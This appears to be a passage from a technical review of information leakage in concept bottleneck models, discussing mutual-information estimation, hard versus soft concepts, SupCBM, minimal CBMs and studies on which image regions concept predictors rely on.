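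The fourth cause is a linear f that can't compute the labelling rule, so g does part of the calculation. When the researchers made the labelling rule non-linear, leakage was higher in seven of nine comparisons. However, the result for one of their three rules, TabularToy, is puzzling. As printed, the label is true when c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − c₁c₂ is at least 2. This is equivalent to c₁ + c₂ + 2c₃ being at least 3, which a linear f can represent exactly, yet the paper reports that a linear f reached only 69 per cent.

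Before building a CBM, designers can check for the last two causes by training several label predictors on the true concepts. If only a flexible one predicts the labels well, a linear f is too simple. If none does, the concept set is probably incomplete.

### Vectors and the limits of estimation

Mutual information is hard to estimate when concepts are real numbers. In a sample of 1,000 knees, g will usually give each knee a slightly different value. A lookup table could then identify every knee, and hence its grade, from the value of any concept, even one that is random noise. Estimating mutual information therefore requires assuming that similar values have similar meanings. The 2025 paper uses the Kraskov-Stögbauer-Grassberger method, which finds each example's three nearest neighbours and checks whether examples that are close in one variable are also close in the other.

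This works less well for vectors, because even the nearest neighbours are far apart. If 10,000 points fill a line of length 1 evenly, neighbours are about 0.0001 apart. In a 16-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the typical spacing is about 10,000^(−1/16), or 0.56. The resulting estimation error depends on the number of dimensions, so subtracting the information in a yes-or-no concept from the information in a 16-number vector would mix that error with real leakage.

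A related problem is that the ICL's normalisation assumes a variable's mutual information with itself equals its entropy. This is true for discrete variables, but for continuous ones that mutual information is infinite, so the score probably depends on how the estimator handles a finite sample.

For concept embedding models, the researchers therefore dropped the subtraction. They measured I(vᵢ; y)/H(y), where vᵢ is the vector for concept i, and compared only models with vectors of the same size. Models whose vectors carried more information about the label had higher label accuracy, but concept accuracy was unrelated to this information. Raising λ reduced leakage in the displayed probabilities, as in ordinary CBMs. But it increased the information the vectors carried about other concepts, so a user who checked only the probabilities would wrongly think leakage had fallen.

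They also found what they call alignment leakage. Each concept has two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and training with simulated interventions can make the vector that a correction selects more informative about the label than the other. A correction then improves the answer partly by giving f more hidden information. The effect appeared on TabularToy and CUB but not on the other three datasets. Some embedding models with a lot of leakage lost no accuracy when all their concepts were corrected, so responding well to interventions is especially weak evidence that a model of this design has little leakage.

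### Information that the model doesn't use

Mutual information measures how much information the concept values contain, but not how f uses it. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, make it possible to see the difference by generating pictures of cartoon robots, which the model must sort into "Glorps" and "Drents" by a rule the researchers know. In the experiment below, the concept set is incomplete because the training robots have only six of the ten foot types in the test set.

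They computed CTL and ICL for four architectures, using one random seed. In a separate test over ten seeds, they intervened with each model's own concept predictions, rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding doesn't change any yes-or-no value, so any loss of accuracy must come from discarding other information. The last column gives the average change on the robots they intervened on.

| Model | CTL | ICL | Change in accuracy with own rounded predictions |
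|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 points |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 points |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 points |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 points |

The energy-based model has almost no measured leakage because it predicts the label from the image until someone intervenes. Its concepts can contain almost no extra information and still have little effect on its answer, so a model can have a low CTL and completely fail the dependence condition.

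In the ordinary CBM, by contrast, CTL is well above zero, but rounding the concepts made no difference. Skirzyński and colleagues trained its f on true concept values, and the exactly zero effect of rounding suggests that f was already receiving rounded predictions. If so, g's probabilities contained leaked information, but it didn't affect the answer. The small differences between the CTL scores mean little because they come from one seed. Averaging can also hide a leak concentrated in one concept, since a mean CTL of 0.052 over 12 concepts could come entirely from one with a CTL of about 0.63.

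Information can reach f in a form that f can't use. On four seeds, a simple classifier recovered whether a robot's feet were pointed or flat from the embedding model's vectors with about 99 per cent accuracy or better, even for types of foot missing from the model's training data, when the classifier itself was trained on robots with those feet. When the researchers instead trained it on the original training robots, as f had been, its accuracy on the new feet ranged from 30 to 90 per cent. The embedding model's label predictor made little use of the information.

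Rounding a model's own concept predictions directly tests whether f uses the extra detail in them. On concepts written by a language model, the label-free CBM lost 7.8 points when its predictions were rounded and 7.8 points when they were replaced with the true values. Nearly all the harm from correcting it therefore came from overwriting the original scores, regardless of the new values. But the test can't distinguish a hidden code from real uncertainty, because rounding 0.6 to 1 discards both.

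## 2024 to 2026: what binary concepts do not guarantee

Researchers disagree about whether a hard concept bottleneck can leak at all. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* rules out such leakage by definition. In *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue that hard models leak through irrelevant concepts. They cite Mahinpei and colleagues, who used random binary concepts to predict parity.

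They partly mean different things by leakage. With random concepts, the true values already contain the information about the label, so comparing predicted concepts with true ones shows no leakage. Sun and colleagues still count this information as leakage, because concepts unrelated to the label shouldn't help predict it.

Whether a hard prediction can leak information also depends on what it is compared with. The usual definitions of leakage compare predictions with the *true* concepts, and a binary prediction can differ from the true value in a way that depends on the label. A hard prediction can't contain anything beyond its own rounded value, however, because that value is all that the label predictor f receives.

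### Leakage through errors

Suppose, for example, that the concept and the label are independent and that each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the true concept predicts the label with 50 per cent accuracy. Suppose also that the concept predictor g makes mistakes only when the concept is 0 and the label is 1, and that it does so in 20 per cent of those cases.

| True concept | Label | g predicts "present" | g predicts "absent" |
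|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 1 | 25% of all cases | 0% |
| Present | 0 | 25% | 0% |
| Absent | 1 | 5% | 20% |
| Absent | 0 | 0% | 25% |

The concept accuracy is 95 per cent. Guessing label 1 for "present" and label 0 for "absent" is right in 25 + 5 + 25 = 55 per cent of cases, 5 points better than is possible using the true concept.

The leaked information comes from the half of cases where the concept is absent. In a tenth of these, g wrongly predicts "present", and the label is certainly 1. In the rest, the label is 1 with probability 0.44, which leaves 0.991 bits of uncertainty. Average uncertainty about the label when the concept is absent therefore falls from 1 bit to 0.9 × 0.991 ≈ 0.892 bits. Averaged over all cases, the prediction adds about 0.05 bits of information about the label beyond the true concept.

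The scores in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* would barely detect this. The predicted concept alone gives only 0.007 bits about the label, so the concepts-task leakage would be 0.007. A score near zero is therefore weaker evidence that a hard model doesn't leak than it looks. The paper's benchmark, the accuracy lost after full correction, can't show whether a hard model leaks either. It compares the corrected model with an f trained on true concepts, and a hard model's f is already trained that way, so the loss is zero by construction.

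Small leaks of this kind can add up. Suppose a model has 112 such concepts, independent of one another and with the same pattern of errors. It would predict "present" for an average of 56 concepts when the label is 0 and about 67 when the label is 1. Predicting label 1 whenever the count is above a cut-off between these averages would be about 86 per cent accurate, even though each concept is 95 per cent accurate.

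An f trained on true concepts would not learn to count them, because the true concepts have no relation to the label. But errors can also help an f that has learned a sensible rule. In the invented collection of knees used earlier, 80 per cent of severe knees and 20 per cent of mild ones have a bone spur, so the true concept allows an accuracy of 80 per cent. Suppose the x-rays are too blurred to show spurs but clearly show the joint space, which reveals the grade. The best possible g gives every severe knee a spur probability of 0.8 and every mild knee 0.2. Thresholding turns these into "spur" for all severe knees and "no spur" for all mild ones. An f trained on true concepts has learned that a spur means severe arthritis, so the model grades every knee correctly.

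This model is hard, its two parts were trained separately, and label errors never influenced g. Yet its accuracy is 20 points higher than the true concept allows, and all 0.72 bits missing from the true concept have leaked. If a radiologist corrected every spur prediction, accuracy would drop to 80 per cent. Real x-rays are unlikely to be this extreme, but the example shows that making a model hard does not guarantee that it is free of leakage, if leakage means information that the true concepts don't contain.

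### How much a list of zeros and ones can hold

Naming one of 200 bird species takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, and 112 binary concepts can hold up to 112 bits. If label errors influence g during training, g could therefore use some of the concepts to encode the species. If eight concepts encoded the species number, each would match its true value about half the time, giving about four errors per photograph. With the other 104 concepts correct, the concept error rate would be 3.6 per cent. Koh and colleagues' independent bird model had a rate of 3.4 per cent, so average concept accuracy would not reveal the code.

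This argument shows that a code would fit, but not that training would find one. A binary code also raises the concept loss more than a soft code does. In the earlier cat-and-dog example, the soft code let g distinguish cats from dogs by moving a probability from 0.95 to 0.90. If f receives thresholded values, g has to push "tail" below 0.5 for every dog. This raises the concept loss for dogs by ln(0.95/0.5) ≈ 0.642 nats, or 0.321 nats averaged over both animals. The binary code reduces the label loss by 0.693 nats, so it lowers the total loss only if the concept weight λ is below about 2.2. The soft code lowered the total loss up to a λ of 12.8, and soft codes with smaller gaps did so at even higher weights.

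Raising λ can therefore remove the incentive for this binary code, which it could not do for soft values. The exception is an image on which g is already unsure, because moving a probability from 0.51 to 0.49 barely changes the concept loss but still changes the binary value.

By this reasoning, rounding makes a code harder to form, while independent training removes both the incentive to form one and f's chance to learn it. Some of the protection that researchers credit to binary values therefore comes from training f on true concepts and not training g on label errors.

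### A fixed label predictor

Sun and colleagues propose SupCBM, a model without a trainable f. For each class, GPT-4 lists five visible parts and six descriptions of each part's shape, colour or size, such as "pointed beak". A fixed table of zeros and ones records which concepts belong to which class. SupCBM scores each class by adding the predicted probabilities of that class's concepts, then predicts the class with the highest total. Because f is fixed, training can't make it amplify a tiny difference between two probabilities.

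For each training image, CLIP selects the two best-matching descriptions of each part from the list for the image's true class. These ten concepts count as present. The training loss is 0.7 times the concept loss plus 0.3 times the label loss, and both terms train g.

| Label accuracy | Birds (CUB) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier without a bottleneck | 86.4% | 88.8% | 70.1% | 84.1% |
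| LaBo, the best earlier model on all four | 83.8% | 87.9% | 69.1% | 82.0% |
| SupCBM | 86.0% | 89.2% | 70.1% | 83.3% |

SupCBM is about as accurate as the classifier without a bottleneck. Sun and colleagues regard this as a success and argue that the model has no leakage, because only concepts that belong to one class and not the other can affect the choice between them. They are right about the sum, but this doesn't restrict what the probabilities in it represent. A gull with a pointed beak gets the label "pointed beak" only if GPT-4 listed that concept for gulls. The concept labels thus depend on the class as well as the picture, and g can predict them well by recognising the class first and then switching on its concepts, which the label loss also encourages.

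To test for leakage, the researchers ranked the concepts by importance and deleted the top ones, expecting a model without leakage to lose accuracy quickly. On CIFAR-100 and a dataset of 102 flower species, SupCBM's accuracy dropped faster than LaBo's. The accuracy of a model with random concepts dropped slowest. After losing the top tenth of its concepts, it still had about 20 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 90 per cent on the flowers.

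This mostly measures how concentrated the useful information is. A jointly trained knee model with a single concept can leak heavily and still lose all its predictive ability when that concept is removed, while a model without leakage may have many concepts that duplicate one another. Despite the paper's title, the test also did not include a hard model, and SupCBM itself sums probabilities.

### Removing the extra information before rounding

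For Almudévar and colleagues, the fault is in the numbers that g produces, whether or not the model rounds them afterwards. Their minimal CBM penalises each number for varying with anything other than its concept, which ordinary training doesn't do. If μ is g's output for a binary concept, the extra term is

γ × ½(μ − t)²,

where t is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. If all knees with a spur get a value of 3, the value can't distinguish severe knees from mild ones. The term is an upper bound, up to a constant, on I(Z;X|C), the information that the concept's value gives about the image once the true concept is known.

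During training, the model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to μ before passing it to f. Suppose g outputs 3.5 for severe knees with a spur and 2.5 for mild ones with a spur. Without noise, f could separate them every time. With noise, a cut-off at 3 would be right only about 69 per cent of the time, and the penalty would be 0.125γ for each knee.

To measure what remained, the researchers left some factors out of the concept set and trained classifiers to predict them. "Extra information" in the table is the share of the uncertainty about these factors that g's outputs remove when the true concepts are known. In MPI3D, a set of synthetic images, the label is an object's shape and the left-out factor is its horizontal position. The concepts, such as colour and size, determine the shape only when combined with that position.

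| Model | MPI3D, extra information | MPI3D, label accuracy | CIFAR-10, extra information | CIFAR-10, label accuracy | CUB, extra information | CUB, label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.5% | 73.8% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Hard autoregressive | 28.2% | 24.2% | 18.2% | 68.9% | 3.9% | 75.5% |
| Hard stochastic | 24.3% | 24.2% | 18.3% | 62.3% | 3.6% | 73.5% |
| Minimal, weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 18.0% | 72.4% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
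| Minimal, strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 17.6% | 70.5% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On MPI3D, the ordinary CBM leaked almost all the information needed for the task. The two hard models had about as much extra information in g's outputs, but f received only binary values, and their accuracy fell to about 24 per cent. This is probably close to the limit set by the true concepts, since the minimal model with a strong penalty reached nearly the same accuracy.

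The stochastic model is also relevant to the capacity argument because Vandenhirtz and colleagues designed it for joint training. If Almudévar and colleagues trained it that way, label errors could influence g. The model still did not develop a binary code for the shape. All the CBMs predicted every MPI3D concept correctly, and correct binary values leave no spare capacity for a code. Joint training with binary values can therefore be safe in practice, at least when the concepts are this easy to predict.

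The weak penalty cut the extra information on MPI3D by more than half but accuracy by only seven points, so a small amount of remaining information can still support a large leak. On CIFAR-10, even the strong penalty removed hardly any of the extra information. The researchers acknowledge that removing all of it is difficult for varied images. The reduction on bird images is uncertain because it is only slightly larger than the variation between runs.

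Almudévar and colleagues call the hard bottleneck ad hoc because it discards the extra information just before f and leaves g's outputs unchanged. They found that this made interventions more effective but did not make g's outputs easier to interpret. That limitation matters less to someone who wants to know what determined the answer, because f uses only the binary values in a model that thresholds its concepts. It does matter if the model shows g's unthresholded outputs to the user, or if another system uses them.

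In the intervention tests, minimal models with a weak or medium penalty did best when experts corrected only some of the concepts. On an animal dataset where all the models had little extra information, the method made almost no difference.

The penalty would also apply to the blurred-knee model, because its predictions vary with the grade among knees that have no spur. But neither the penalty nor rounding would change the earlier bird model that infers black legs from the plumage, because its predictions can all be correct while containing no information beyond the concept.

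### Looking at the right part of the image

Raman and colleagues first studied this problem in images where shortcuts should not exist. Each image has one, two, four or eight positions, and each position holds a square or a triangle. The concepts are the shapes at these positions, and knowing the shape on the left does not help predict the shape on the right. The researchers trained concept predictors with three to seven layers, all of which reached perfect concept accuracy.

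They then searched for the changes outside a concept's position that would most alter its predicted probability. The probability changed by at least 0.4 on average for every model, and by more than 0.9 for those with seven layers. Depth seemed to be responsible, since the pattern remained when they controlled for the number of parameters or the size of the area each unit could respond to. Neither penalising large weights nor training on altered images brought the change in probability below 0.6 without lowering accuracy.

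A change of 0.9 will usually flip a binary value, so hard models are vulnerable too. But this is a severe test, because the search can produce images unlike anything in the training data. A gentler test is to black out a region of the image. For the seven-layer model, covering the relevant shape changed its concept probability by an average of 0.50, compared with 0.05 for covering another shape. By that measure, the model's concept predictions depended mostly on the relevant shape.

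For the bird model, covering the body part that a concept describes changed the predicted probability by 0.113 on average, barely more than the 0.107 for covering an unrelated part. In one photograph, the model still predicted the tail colour after the researchers had covered the tail. The difference was larger on COCO, a set of photographs of everyday scenes in which the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons, where the figures were 0.144 and 0.095. A label-free CBM did no better on birds, with 0.053 and 0.052.

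Rounding can hide the little evidence that a soft model gives. If covering the tail lowers the probability of "black tail" from 0.95 to 0.84, a user of the soft model can at least see that it has become less certain, whereas a thresholded model gives a value of 1 both times.

Such predictions can stay accurate because concepts are correlated. Suppose 98 per cent of birds with a yellow crown have a yellow belly, and 98 per cent of birds without a yellow crown don't. A model can then predict the belly colour from the crown with an error rate of 2 per cent, without using the belly. Raman and colleagues prove a more general result, in which the error depends on how closely the concepts are correlated and how often the useful clues occur.

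Models trained on more combinations of concepts predicted each concept more consistently. The researchers compared images that shared the true value of a concept but differed in other ways, and recorded the largest difference in the concept's predicted probability. For models trained on half of the available combinations, this difference averaged 0.06 for the synthetic images and 0.14 for CUB and COCO.

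### Playing cards and chest x-rays

If the problem lies in the data, an ordinary CBM trained on suitable images should predict each concept from the right part of the image. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, tested this with pictures of three playing cards. The concepts are the cards, such as "four of clubs", and the label is the poker hand they form.

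The playing-card dataset has three versions of 10,000 images each. The first shows cards drawn at random from a full pack. The second balances the hands, so some cards appear together more often than others. The third uses only 11 cards and always shows the same three for a given hand, much as all birds of a species share their attributes in CUB. In that version, the two and the four of hearts appear only together, in the straight flush, so nothing in the training data indicates which pixels belong to which card.

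The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network to the pixels that contributed to it. With random or balanced hands, most concepts had 70 to 80 per cent of their positive relevance on the correct card. A network trained without concept labels had 30 to 40 per cent there, about what an even spread over three cards would give. With fixed hands, most concepts had a low share on the correct card. The exceptions included the fours of clubs and spades, and the four of clubs had appeared with different cards in different hands.

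Concept accuracy did not show which models relied on the wrong parts of the input. The fixed-hand models did, yet they had the highest accuracy at 99.99 per cent, compared with 99.93 for random cards and 99.91 for balanced hands.

The fixed-hand models also leaked information through their concept values. The value for "four of clubs" could predict whether the six and nine of diamonds were present, which Furby and colleagues attribute to the extra information that values between 0 and 1 can carry. A hard bottleneck would remove almost all of this leakage, because at 99.99 per cent accuracy the rounded values are nearly identical to the true ones. But rounding would not change which pixels g uses. The models might well fail to recognise a two of hearts in an unfamiliar hand, though the researchers did not test this.

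The results for real images were weaker. Furby and colleagues trained models on CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest x-rays, using 13 findings such as "fracture" and "edema" as concepts. They compared the pixels each model used with outlines drawn by radiologists. Even for the best concepts, just under 40 per cent of the positive relevance fell inside the outlines. When they restricted the data to the most common combinations of three, four or five findings, the models used similar pixels for every finding present. Training on the full dataset made the pixels used for each finding more distinct, but did not increase the share of relevance inside the outlines for every finding.

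The full dataset's concept labels were extracted automatically from radiology reports, and the researchers counted uncertain findings as present. Concept accuracy was only about 75 per cent. A hard model trained on these labels would pass on many wrong values, and rounding would remove any sign of doubt about them. The study's recommendations for the data are that a concept should be visible whenever it is labelled present, and that concepts should occur in many different combinations.

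### How a network organises the evidence

Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, examine the filters in g, a convolutional network. A filter is a unit that responds to one kind of pattern anywhere in the image. The researchers sort the filters into 16 groups, each made up of filters that tend to respond together, and compute two scores. Group coherence is high if the filters in a group respond mainly to the same concept. Concept coverage is the share of a concept's relevant filters that fall into a single group. The integrity score is the square root of the product of the two scores.

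They also add a term to the training loss that makes filters within a group respond more alike and filters in different groups less alike. On birds, this raised coherence from 0.610 to 0.858 and integrity from 0.500 to 0.617, while concept accuracy barely changed, at 90.8 and 90.6 per cent. Concept accuracy is therefore a poor indicator of how the network arrives at its concepts.

Huang and colleagues removed the image backgrounds to test whether the organisation matters. The table shows what share of its original label accuracy each model lost.

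| Model | Birds (CUB) | Animals (AwA2) | Faces (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 44.9% | 40.0% | 41.3% |
| Concept embedding model | 48.5% | 52.1% | 49.7% |
| CBM with the grouping term | 41.5% | 28.6% | 30.4% |

The grouped model lost the least accuracy on all three datasets, but it still depended heavily on the background. Its concept accuracy fell much less, by about 5 percentage points on birds. Over 112 attributes, that still adds five or six errors per photograph, and a list of binary values would also have contained them.

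With only 10 per cent of the concept labels, the grouped model kept 92 per cent of its label accuracy on birds, the concept embedding model 86 per cent and the ordinary CBM 16 per cent. Huang and colleagues conclude that coherent groups help a model make better use of scarce concept labels. The result could also reflect leakage, because a model that passes label information around its concepts would be little affected by losing concept labels. The concept embedding model has a side channel that allows this. Repeating the test with binary values and an independently trained f would help to separate the two explanations.

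The evidence for the integrity score is still thin. Every figure comes from a single training run, and the researchers describe the links with robustness as associations. The score also depends on the number of groups, falling from 0.693 with 8 groups to 0.383 with 64. With 112 bird concepts and 16 groups, most concepts have to share a group, so a high score doesn't mean that each concept has its own evidence. Filters that respond to plumage could also form a coherent group for "black legs", so a high score doesn't guarantee that the evidence is the right kind. Rounding g's outputs after training would not change the score, which depends only on the filters and the true concept labels.
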